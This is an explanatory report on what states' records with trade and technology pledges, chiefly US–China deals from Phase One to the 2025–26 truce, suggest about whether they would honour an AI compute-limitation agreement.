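# What states' records on trade and technology commitments suggest about whether they would honour an AI limitation agreement

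## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI limitation agreement would commit states to cap or halt some AI development, for example by limiting the computing power used to train a model. No such agreement exists, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. The drafts generally need the United States and China to take part, because companies in those two countries build the most capable systems.

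If the two governments agreed to limit AI, what could each infer from the other's record on earlier promises about whether it would keep this one? A government that wrongly trusted the other, and held its own companies to the limit while the other side trained larger models in secret, would fall behind in a technology that both regard as central to economic and military power.

States have promised each other to buy soybeans, keep exporting rare earths, report their subsidies, stop selling missile parts and stop stealing trade secrets, and in many cases someone has checked whether they did. Some writers treat this record, especially China's part of it, as a warning about any AI treaty. Others think little follows from it, because a promise to stop a training run differs from a promise to buy soybeans in what is at stake and who can check compliance.

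### What an AI limitation agreement might contain

A sketch helps here, with numbers chosen only for illustration. The two governments agree that no developer on their territory may train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetical operations. (Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data, and the count of operations measures how much computing went into it.) An outsider cannot reliably read that count off the finished model. An outsider can count chips, though, and chips put a ceiling on the total:

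C = N × r × u × t

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, r the operations each chip can perform per second, u the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t the time in seconds. If r is 10¹⁵, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022, and u is 0.4, a site with 100,000 such chips needs about 290 days to reach the cap, and a site with 20,000 needs about four years.

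So the cap alone would not be enough. Each government would also have to declare every data centre above a certain size and admit inspectors, who would count the chips and compare the operators' logs with the declared use. To cheat, a government would then have to run a forbidden job at a declared site and falsify the logs, or build a large site and hide it. The agreement might also include an inducement, such as a US promise to keep licensing chip exports to China for as long as China stays under the cap.

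These duties line up, some better than others, with four kinds of promise that states have made on trade and technology.

| Kind of pledge | What a state promises | Example from trade or technology | Nearest duty in the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase pledge | To buy a stated amount of another state's goods or services | China's pledges to buy US farm goods | None in the core of the agreement |
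| Supply pledge | To keep selling or licensing a good to another state | China's 2025 promise on rare earths | Licensing chip exports to a partner that stays under the cap |
| Disclosure pledge | To report information or to admit inspectors | Reporting subsidies to the World Trade Organization | Declaring data centres and opening them to inspectors |
| Restraint pledge | Not to do something | Not selling missile parts | Training nothing above the cap |

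One deal can include several of these kinds of pledge. An example is the Busan truce, the trade arrangement that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in South Korea in October 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to effectively eliminate export controls on rare earths, which is a supply pledge, and another to halt the flow of fentanyl precursors into the United States, which is a restraint pledge. China could keep one and break the other, so there may be no single answer to whether it honoured the truce.

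Purchase pledges are the easiest commitments to count, but they have the weakest counterpart in an AI agreement. The agreement sketched here relies mostly on restraint and disclosure. A side deal could have China promise to buy American chips, partly so that the seller knew how many it had, but even that might be hard to get. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese firms can buy under licence, as the country tries to build its own.

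### Where US–China talks on AI stand

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI since at least May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva. That November, in Lima, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a single sentence of principle and did not provide for inspections or reporting.

Talks resumed under Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to a new round on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that it belonged to the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts. On the American side, Bessent,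 who also negotiates on trade, pressed for an AI incident channel before the leaders met. Some of the people who would negotiate an AI agreement have therefore seen at close range how the other side keeps or breaks its trade promises.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a regular dialogue between the two governments on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement on a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed these points, the US in a fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and China through its state news agency, Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026). The White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua has continued to write "artificial intelligence" in its English reports.

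The incident channel is the closest thing the United States and China have to a disclosure pledge on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Without a definition of an incident, it would be hard to show that either government had failed to report one.

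American officials have also put limits on what the talks may become. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that in early October Trump turned down calls for joint safety work and instead announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six US technology companies. Treasury Secretary Bessent was more open to cooperation. He said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

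Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". As Bessent described it, this is a restraint pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting. The pledge is a poor candidate for a later test of compliance, because one party has described it on television and the other has not confirmed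 it in its own readout.

None of these arrangements limits AI development. They do not cap computing power, stop a training run or require anyone to declare a data centre, and as of early December 2026 the two governments had announced nothing that does. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, proposed that the dialogue next discuss developers' duties before they release a system. The magazine still described the next session as set for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle what follows the trade truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce runs until 10 January 2027.

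Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit thought substantial cooperation unlikely any time soon, because the United States and China both see AI as a field of economic and military competition. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced a slowdown that month, but these company decisions bind no state. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent.

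### Measuring whether a state kept a promise

*Compliance* means conduct that matches what a state promised, whatever its reasons. For example, a state that promises not to train AI models using more than 10²⁷ operations, but doesn't own enough chips to do so, complies without giving anything up. Its clean record would be weak evidence about what it would do once it had the chips.

The simplest measure of whether a state kept a numerical promise is the *fulfilment rate*, the amount delivered divided by the amount promised. The result depends on the *baseline*, the level of trade or conduct from which one measures the promised change. Suppose a state imports $100 billion of a partner's goods in a normal year, promises to raise that to $150 billion, and reaches $120 billion. Its fulfilment rate is 120/150, or 80%, measured against the promised total, but 20/50, or 40%, measured against the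 promised increase. If the negotiators had instead used a bad year as the baseline, when imports were only $80 billion, the same $120 billion would be 40/70 of the promised increase, or about 57%. Two analysts can therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two for the same conduct without either having made a mistake. Readers can interpret a fulfilment rate only if they know the baseline and whether the rate measures the total or the increase.

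*Verification* is how one party checks whether another is complying. Verifying purchases takes almost no extra work, because American customs officers record a soybean cargo when it leaves and Chinese officers record it when it arrives, so each government can compare the other's figures with its own. A training run in one country creates no such record in the other.

Weak verification also distorts the compliance record. If a state breaks ten promises out of fifty and its partners detect only four of the ten, its compliance rate appears to be 92% when it is actually 80%. Compliance will therefore tend to look better than it is in fields where cheating is hard to detect, unless suspicious partners start to count violations that never happened.

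### Breach, withdrawal, partial performance and incapacity

People often say that a state "broke its word" when they mean one of several quite different things.

A *breach* is conduct that violates a promise still in force. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade, and its foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989.

*Lawful withdrawal* means leaving an agreement in the way the agreement allows. In December 2001, the United States gave the six months' notice that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required, and it left in June 2002.

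*Partial performance* means that a state does only some of what it promised. China made large purchases under the Phase One deal, the US–China trade agreement of January 2020, but they fell well short of the targets.

*Failure through incapacity* occurs when a state tries to keep a commitment but cannot. The United States missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's 2012 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and finished only in 2023, because building and running safe destruction plants took far longer than planned.

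In law these categories overlap. A missed deadline or a half-met target can be a breach whatever the reason, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that sets out the general rules, lets a party suspend its own duties when the other side has committed a material breach. Each side in a dispute therefore has a reason to claim that the other breached first. The categories are still worth separating because they support different predictions. A partner in an AI agreement would fear secret breach most, and inspections are the remedy. Inspections do nothing about withdrawal. The length of the notice period matters there, since a state could lawfully spend those months building data centres and start a larger training run on the day the cap lapsed. Incapacity is also possible, since a government might sign in good faith and then find that it could not see what its own companies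 were running.

Much of the recent US–China record is harder to classify than these examples because it consists of fact sheets and leaders' statements, which usually have no withdrawal clause. When one side stops doing what a fact sheet describes, there may be no agreed way to tell whether it broke a commitment or merely ended an arrangement.

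## Purchase targets in the 2020 US–China deal and in pledges by US allies

In the Phase One deal, China promised to buy stated amounts of American goods and services in 2020 and 2021. Two figures are cited for how well it kept that promise, 57% and zero, and the same economist calculated both from the same trade data.

Governments other than China have also made numerical commitments to the United States. Japan accepted a target for computer chips in the 1980s, and the European Union, Japan and South Korea made large purchase or investment pledges in 2025 under threat of tariffs. Comparing their records with China's helps to show which outcomes were particular to China and which tend to follow from such promises.

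### How the Phase One targets worked

The deal followed a trade war. The United States had put tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese imports since 2018, and China had responded with tariffs on $110 billion of US trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). The deal used 2017, the last year before those tariffs, as its baseline. Inside U.S. Trade's *Bown* reports that China promised to buy at least $76.7 billion more from the United States in 2020 than it had in 2017, and $123.3 billion more in 2021. Together, the increases equal the $200 billion that Donald Trump advertised.

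Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the purchases throughout. *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022) gives the targets as totals of $227.9 billion for 2020 and $274.5 billion for 2021, or $502.4 billion together. Subtracting the promised increase from either year's total leaves the 2017 baseline of $151.2 billion.

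Using 2017 as the baseline made the target harder to meet than it looked. US sales to China fell in 2018 and 2019 (soybean exports alone fell from $12 billion to $3 billion in the first year of the trade war), so China had to return to its 2017 level of purchases before any counted towards the extra $200 billion. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (2020) pointed this out while the deal was still running.

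Only purchases of listed farm goods, energy, manufactured goods and services counted towards the targets. The list left out products that had made up 27% of US goods exports to China in 2017, and sales of those products did worse than sales of the listed ones. For aircraft, orders counted as well as deliveries. The negotiators set the targets in dollars instead of tonnes or barrels, so a rise in prices would bring China closer to them even if it bought no more goods.

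The agreement allowed both governments' official statistics as evidence, and the two sets do not always agree. Bown's final tally uses US export figures, as do the other American counts discussed below.

### How one set of purchases scores both 57 percent and zero

Bown found that China bought $288.8 billion of the covered goods and services in 2020 and 2021. Write D for that amount, B for two years of purchases at the 2017 level ($302.4 billion) and X for the promised extra ($200 billion). Then:

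Share of the promised total = D / (B + X) = 288.8 / 502.4 ≈ 57%

Share of the promised increase = (D − B) / X = (288.8 − 302.4) / 200 ≈ −7%

Over the deal's two years, China bought $13.6 billion less from the United States than if it had matched its 2017 purchases each year, so Bown wrote that it had bought none of the extra $200 billion the deal called for.

The 57% is accurate but easy to misread as China doing a bit more than half of what was asked. If China had ignored the deal and kept buying at its 2017 rate, it would have reached 302.4/502.4, or about 60%. If it had delivered half of the promised increase, it would have reached 80%. Everything China newly promised therefore lies between 60% and 100% on this scale, so the share of the increase is the better measure of whether China kept its new promise. Neither figure measures the deal's effect, because nobody knows what China would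 have bought in those two years without it.

The US government gives different figures in the Federal Register's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), the notice that opened a compliance investigation. It puts the promise at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, which means China bought roughly 59% of the promised total. If the promised increase was still $200 billion, the notice's baseline must be about $167 billion a year, which is higher than Bown's, but the notice does not explain how the total was calculated. The conclusion about the increase is the same, because a shortfall of more than $200 billion means that purchases fell below the baseline, whatever it was.

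"None of the extra" is a net result, and the categories behind it differ a good deal. Bown reports how much of each target China reached and how large each category was in 2017, and the Congressional Research Service lists the promised increases. Together these allow a rough reconstruction, in billions of dollars over the two years:

| Category | Two years at the 2017 level (approx.) | Promised extra | Share of total target reached | Purchases compared with two years at the 2017 level (approx.) |
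|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 42 | 32.0 | 83% | +19 |
| Energy | 15 | 52.4 | 37% | +10 |
| Manufactured goods | 133 | 77.7 | 59% | −9 |
| Services | 112 | 37.9 | 52% | −34 |
| All | 302 | 200.0 | 57% | −14 |

China bought more American farm goods than before the trade war, delivering about 60% of the promised increase. It also bought more energy, but its purchases of American services collapsed, which more than cancelled both gains. Over the two years, China bought about $20 billion more in American goods than it would have at the 2017 level, roughly an eighth of the increase in goods it had promised.

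Energy has the lowest score in the table even though its sales grew, because its target was so far above the starting point. *Reviewing China's Phase One Purchases in 2020* (Schonberg 2021) shows the same effect in figures from the US–China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. China met 58% of its 2020 goods target: 82% for farm goods, 57% for manufactured goods and 37% for energy. The energy target was 242% above the 2017 level, so buying the same amount as in 2017 would have met only 29% of it. The manufactured goods target was 49% above the 2017 level, so buying the same amount would have met 67%. Meeting 37% of the energy target therefore meant buying about a quarter more than in 2017, while meeting 57% of the manufactured goods target meant buying about 15% less.

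The council's 58% is close to Bown's 59% for 2020, but this is weak confirmation because the council drew its Phase One graphs from the Peterson Institute's data.

Within manufactured goods, the two largest American exports before the trade war did worst. Car exports reached 39% of their target, and aircraft, engines and parts reached 18%. Exports of semiconductors and the machines that make them did well.

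### Why China fell short

The pandemic is a good explanation for the shortfall in services. Travel had made up more than half of US services exports to China, and in 2020 both tourism and business travel fell by 90%. The Chinese government could not have restored that travel, whatever it had promised. But the Congressional Research Service estimates that China met only about 60% of its commitment for goods alone, so excluding services barely improves its record.

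The pandemic explains less of the shortfall in goods. China's total imports were about the same in 2020 as in 2019 and were 31% higher in 2021, so Chinese buyers were spending on imports, but not enough on American products. Purchases were also behind from the start, reaching 54% of the pro-rated target by the end of June 2020. The promised increase for 2021 was 60% larger than the one for 2020.

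Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX from March 2019 until late 2020 after two crashes, and Boeing stopped building it for a time. China cancelled orders in April 2020. The Biden administration complained that Chinese policy was also holding back sales, and Chinese regulators did not tell airlines how to return the model to service until December 2021. The grounding alone does not explain the 18%, because new orders would have counted towards the target even without deliveries.

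The deal also left tariffs in place. Bown argues that China's remaining duties on American goods may have shifted purchases from private companies to state-owned ones. Carmakers such as Tesla and BMW had moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States in 2018 and did not move it back when China lifted its extra duty on cars.

Bown also estimated that the United States would have sold $26 billion more in 2020 and $39 billion more in 2021 if there had been no trade war and its exports had grown in line with the wider market. Adding these amounts to actual purchases gives about $354 billion, or 70% of the target, so purchases would probably have fallen well short even without the tariffs.

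This suggests that the targets were out of reach when the two governments signed. In the week after the signing, *Unappreciated hazards of the US-China phase one deal* (Bown, 2020) called them "even more unrealistic than first believed". Two years later, Bown told The Diplomat (2022) that the $200 billion figure may have been chosen as a big, memorable number to campaign on. In energy, part of the obstacle was US supply. Bown cites a Bloomberg report that the US industry had told the Trump administration in January 2020 that it lacked the capacity to supply what China had promised to buy.

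A government's control over buyers varies by product. State-owned companies buy much of China's imported grain and energy, and Beijing can pressure them. It has much less influence over which car a family buys or where a student enrols. Farm goods came closest to their target, which fits this explanation, but an outbreak of African swine fever had already raised China's demand for foreign pork before the deal. China's pork imports from other countries also rose about fivefold.

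Some evidence suggests that China's own choices contributed to the shortfall. The Congressional Research Service attributes part of it to China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy, which are hard to reconcile with a promise to buy more from the United States. It adds that China rushed empty shipping containers home from US ports before American exporters could reload them, which may have reduced sales.

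Nobody has divided the shortfall among these causes, and the data may not allow it. The United States asked for a figure that specialists thought China could not reach, China agreed to it, and then a pandemic arrived. Bown saw "some degree of bad faith on both sides" in signing at all. The purchase record is weak evidence of how China treats promises it is able to keep, because it is unclear whether China could have made most of the promised purchases, measured by value. Farm goods offer the best such evidence, and China delivered more than half of the promised increase in those.

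### The promises that were not about purchases

Most of the agreement's chapters covered matters other than purchases. China agreed to protect trade secrets, stop forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, remove technical barriers to American farm goods and open its financial sector.

China's record on farm rules looks fairly good. In October 2020 the Trump administration reported that China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on agriculture, although the administration was two weeks from an election and had reason to promote the deal. Schonberg also found progress in agriculture, financial services and intellectual property after the first year, and Bown thought these parts of the deal worth keeping.

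China kept its commitments on finance, but they were modest. It lowered some limits on foreign ownership and licensed a few US firms. It promised only to review applications from Mastercard, Visa and American Express. The Congressional Research Service notes that China still required foreign card companies to work through joint ventures with Chinese firms.

Of these promises, the ban on forced technology transfer is the hardest to assess. It is also the closest to a limit on AI training, because it is a pledge of restraint that outsiders can seldom check. China had always denied the practice it promised to stop, and no customs records exist that could show whether anything changed. In its notice of October 2025, the US alleges that China appears to have broken its commitments on technology transfer, intellectual property, agriculture and finance. The US gives no examples in the notice and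 asks the public to supply them.

The United States had obligations too. On 14 February 2020, the day the agreement took effect, it halved its 15% tariff on one large group of Chinese goods, and it suspended a planned tariff on another. Washington could take both steps by itself, and it took them on schedule.

### What happened when the United States complained

The Office of the United States Trade Representative, which negotiates for Washington, called the deal "historic and enforceable" in *United States and China Reach Phase One Trade Agreement* (2019). The enforcement clause gave the two sides 90 days to settle a complaint by talking. After that, either could take "proportionate" action, which the agreement did not specify. The agreement set up no independent panel to decide who was right. For events outside either side's control, such as a natural disaster, it only required the governments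 to consult each other, so it did not settle how far a pandemic excused China.

The United States did not open a formal investigation until 24 October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended and six days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan. The timing makes it hard to tell whether the investigation was a late attempt at enforcement or a bargaining move. The notice listed tariffs, fees on services and import restrictions as possible responses, and officials scheduled a hearing for December.

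China's commerce ministry rejected the charge in February 2026, saying that China had fully implemented its commitments despite the pandemic. It accused the United States of violating "the spirit of the agreement" through export controls and investment restrictions (Wang 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). The trade figures contradict China's claim about purchases unless the pandemic cancelled the targets. The complaint about export controls has some merit as a description of the relationship, but the controls did not obviously reduce the purchases counted towards the targets in 2020 and 2021. Bown found that US sales of semiconductors and chipmaking machines sped up, partly because Chinese firms were stockpiling before the controls could cut them off.

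The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that same month that the investigation would continue. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking what the office might do if it found a violation, and no finding appears to have followed since. A partner that breaks a deal like this one would face no penalty for years, and might then be able to bargain it away in the next negotiation. The same clause would weaken an AI agreement, because a state could finish a large training run during the 90 days of talks.

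### Japan's 20 percent chip share

In the 1980s, Americans accused Japan of closing its market. In the semiconductor agreement of 1986, Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan. In a confidential side letter, the Japanese government acknowledged the US industry's expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would rise from about 9% to slightly more than 20% within five years, and said it would welcome that increase. American negotiators treated the letter as a commitment, while Japanese officials said they had only acknowledged the industry's hope.

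In April 1987, before the deadline, President Ronald Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, television sets and power tools. He tied a little under half of that amount to below-cost sales in other countries and the rest to the lack of progress in opening Japan's market. The United States lifted the tariffs tied to below-cost sales before the end of 1987, after prices had risen, and kept the rest until 1991.

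The foreign share had reached only about 14% by 1991. By the measures used for the Phase One purchases, that was 70% of the promised level and a little under half of the promised rise. The two governments then signed a new agreement, which put the 20% figure in the public text, set the end of 1992 as the date for reaching it and said it was not a guarantee. The share was 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992, fell below 20% for much of 1993 and then rose well above that level.

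Japan missed the deadline in the 1986 agreement by more than a year and barely met the one in the 1991 agreement, so whether it kept its word depends on which agreement is used. Its government did not buy the chips, but most of the buyers were large electronics companies that its trade ministry dealt with constantly and could press to buy foreign chips. Other factors also raised the foreign share of the market. "Foreign" included South Korean memory makers, whose sales were growing everywhere, and Japanese customers were starting to buy more personal computers with American processors. The sanctions may have worked, but the share would probably have risen somewhat without them.

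Japan was also a military ally that relied on the United States for its defence and much of its export income. China could answer American tariffs with its own in 2018, which Japan could not have done in 1987.

### The EU's energy pledge

In July 2025 the European Union and Trump agreed that the United States would cap tariffs on most European goods at 15% and the EU would buy $750 billion of American energy by the end of 2028. In the joint statement that the European Commission (2025) published in August, the EU "intends to procure" the energy, with an "expected offtake" of that value. The German Marshall Fund (2025), a transatlantic policy institute, noted that this was softer than the earlier language about purchases. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the whole framework as non-binding.

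The target implies about $250 billion a year, and EU buyers bought about $75 billion in 2024. According to Bloomberg's *EU's $750 Billion Energy Deal With Trump Looks Hard to Reach* (2025), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the estimate rested on replacing the remaining Russian fuel with American supplies. That replacement would fall far short of the target. German Marshall Fund's *Powering Forward* estimates that replacing Russia's gas might add $7–8 billion a year in American liquefied natural gas (LNG), and that meeting the full target would mean buying far more gas than Europe needs.

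Evenett (2026), in *One Year Since Turnberry*, compared the first nine months under the deal with the same months a year earlier. US exports of the listed energy products rose 29%, from $53.5 billion to $69.0 billion, but this total was only about 41% of the pace needed to reach $750 billion by the end of 2028. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Evenett found that sales of all integrated circuits, a broader category, were about $0.36 billion a month, while spreading the pledge evenly over the period would require about $1 billion a month.

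The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Strengthening Transatlantic Energy Security* (2026) puts US energy exports to the EU at about $82 billion for the first nine months of 2026, nearly 38% more than a year before. If that total covers roughly the products in the pledge, the EU is buying at 44% of the promised rate of $250 billion a year. Purchases at the 2024 level would have reached 30%, so the EU has delivered about a fifth of the promised increase. That is a smaller share of the total commitment than China's 57%, but a larger share of the increase, since China's purchases fell below their baseline.

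Price changes also affect these figures because the pledge is in dollars. Komersant Ukrainian's *EU cuts energy costs from the US despite loud promises*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU imported larger volumes late in 2025 but spent less because oil and gas prices fell.

The Commission says that the EU is on track to meet the target. Corlin (2026), in *Four things to know one year after the Turnberry agreement*, quotes a senior official predicting that the EU will exceed it, and reports the Commission's figure of more than $250 billion for 2025 alone. That figure adds signed deals to actual imports. The consultancy Kpler put actual imports of American oil and LNG in 2025 at $73.7 billion, so most of the Commission's total presumably consists of contracts for later years. Counting a contract at signing is defensible, provided that deliveries under it are not counted again.

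Companies, not the European Commission, buy Europe's oil and gas, and they choose by price. News Sniffer's *EU's $750bn energy pledge to US is 'fantasy'*, relaying a Politico report, quotes a Commission official as saying, "This is not something the EU can guarantee." A year later, Politico's review *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep* (Gijs, Munster and colleagues, 2026) judged that the energy pledge was never realistic.

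The EU did better on its promise to remove tariffs on American industrial goods, which it could keep through legislation without depending on buyers. European lawmakers froze the measure for a time as Trump kept threatening new tariffs, but the EU removed the duties on 1 July 2026. The United States has also had trouble with its side of the deal. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 2025 tariffs were illegal, and the White House had to rebuild them on another legal basis. European officials said they would not object as long as the replacements stayed under the 15% cap.

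### The Japanese and South Korean investment pledges

Japan promised in July 2025 to put $550 billion into projects in the United States in return for a 15% tariff instead of the 25% Trump had threatened. Its government can deliver the money more directly than the Commission can, because the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation can provide part of it.

*対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises a Finance Ministry paper of October 2026, which gives the latest figures. Japan and the United States had announced seven projects worth about $130 billion, among them gas-fired power stations, small nuclear reactors and a chip factory in New York State. By the end of September, lenders had agreed to lend about $11 billion for five of them, including about $3.7 billion from the state bank. The announced projects are worth 24% of Japan's pledge, and the agreed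 loans are worth 2% of it. The ministry's figure of 8.4% is the loans as a share of the value of the announced projects.

Large construction projects draw money slowly, so a low figure after fourteen months need not mean that Japan is stalling. Loan commitments had stood at only about $2.2 billion in July, according to 金融界's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Still, the Finance Ministry wrote that lending had not gone as planned. The government had set the state bank's budget so that the bank could respond at once to about $400 billion of projects.

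Several parties can delay the funding. Japanese law lets the state bank lend only where it can count on repayment, and the two governments agreed in their memorandum that nothing in it may conflict with either country's laws. Japan's commercial banks hold mostly yen and have been reluctant to raise long-term dollars, which is expensive for them, so Tokyo has asked American banks such as JPMorgan for help. Washington has sent Tokyo a list of candidate projects, and the Japanese minister in charge told parliament that the timing depends partly on the United States. Japan also has little reason to hurry, because 90% of the profits go to the American side once Japan has recovered its money with interest.

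South Korea promised $350 billion. Under the terms the two governments published in November 2025, $150 billion is for shipbuilding and $200 billion is cash investment. South Korea does not have to pay more than $20 billion of the cash in any year, and at that rate it would take ten years to pay it all. About ten weeks later, in January 2026, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods because the country had not carried out its side of the deal, and then withdrew the threat. When he made the threat, it was far too early to judge South Korea's performance against a ten-year schedule.

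## The US–China truce of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States and China fought a second, sharper trade war. US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. China responded with its own tariffs and by requiring licences to export rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors, lasers and weapons. China refines most of the world's supply, so these rules could halt factories abroad within weeks. The Busan truce paused both sides' harshest measures.

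Unlike the Phase One deal, the truce relies heavily on supply and restraint pledges as well as purchases, and no pandemic has disrupted it. But the two governments published separate accounts of it rather than a common text, and those accounts differ most on the numbers.

### What each side promised

The American entries in the table come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) and, for September, from the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) and ChinaTechNews.com's *US China trade deal* (2026). The Chinese entries come from the Chinese commerce ministry's explanation of the September results, published on 28 September 2026, and from Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes*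 (2026), which summarises the ministry's May statement. "US" or "China" in brackets marks an item that only that government announced.

| Subject | Busan, October 2025 | Beijing, May 2026 | Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese soybean purchases | 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025, then at least 25 million in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028 (US) | – | – |
| Other Chinese purchases | Sorghum and logs, with no amount (US) | At least $17 billion a year of other farm goods from 2026 to 2028, with 2026 prorated (US) | At least 10 million tonnes of coal in each of 2027 and 2028 (US) |
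| Rare earths | China pauses its October 2025 controls (both) and issues general licences for American users and their suppliers (US) | China will address American concerns about shortages (US wording; the accounts differ) | Both sides keep working to return shipments to "appropriate levels" (US) |
| Tariffs | The US removes 10 percentage points, and both sides keep higher tariffs suspended for a year (both) | Cuts of similar size on each side (China) | Cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction (both) |
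| Other export controls | The US pauses its "affiliates rule", and China pauses controls on some American companies (both) | – | The pauses continue to 10 January 2027 (both) |
| American barriers to Chinese food | – | The US will work on its automatic detention of Chinese dairy and aquatic products (China) | A joint working group on farm trade (both) |

Every purchase total in the table comes from the US government alone. For example, the Chinese ministry said a lower tariff would help China import American coal in 2027 and 2028, but it gave no tonnage. In May, each government also left out something the other wanted. Roy (2026) noted in *U.S. says China to buy $17 billion of agricultural goods annually* that the Chinese account did not mention the $17 billion and the American account did not mention tariff cuts.

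The two sides also describe the Busan tariff terms differently. The White House wrote that China would suspend all the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025. China suspended most of them but kept an additional 10% tariff on American goods, matching the 10% that the United States kept on Chinese goods. Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) confirms that China's 10% tariff is still in place.

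### Soybeans

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 23 September 2026 that China was meeting its soybean pledge, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Trade Representative Greer said the same on 20 November, in an interview that EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) summarises. Yet about two weeks before Bessent spoke, China had bought slightly less than half of the 25 million tonnes it had pledged, by a Reuters count in China Economic Review's *China buys 1MN tons of soy ahead of US summit* (2026). According to one forecast, US soybean exports to China would fall by 33% in fiscal 2026.

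These statements can all be true, because they refer to different measures and different periods. A sale is a contract, and the cargo may ship months after the buyer signs it. American farmers harvest soybeans mainly in September and October, so much of what China orders in late summer ships in autumn or winter. Export statistics record shipments, while officials judging the pledge have mostly talked about purchases.

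The year for counting purchases could also be defined in three ways. The fact sheet's wording, 25 million tonnes "in each of 2026, 2027, and 2028", suggests calendar years. The US government's fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Soybean traders use a marketing year that begins with the harvest on 1 September. Jim Sutter, the head of the US Soybean Export Council, applied the 25 million tonnes to the 2026/27 marketing year in an interview with Yin (2026), *US soybean export council highlights China market's key role*.

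A rough calculation shows how exports could fall by a third while China kept its promise. Sutter put China's purchases in the 2024/25 marketing year, which nearly coincides with fiscal 2025, at 24.2 million tonnes. If the forecast fall of 33% is in tonnes, it leaves about 16 million for fiscal 2026. Most of that would be the first 12 million tonnes pledged at Busan. Bessent said in January 2026 that China had finished buying them, which was a few weeks late by the fact sheet's schedule. Only about 4 million tonnes of the 2026 pledge would then have shipped by the end of September. China could still buy the other 21 million by 31 December and receive most of them in fiscal 2027.

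Fiscal 2026 also began badly. Because the trade war was still going on, China bought almost no American soybeans in October 2025, normally one of the busiest months for exports.

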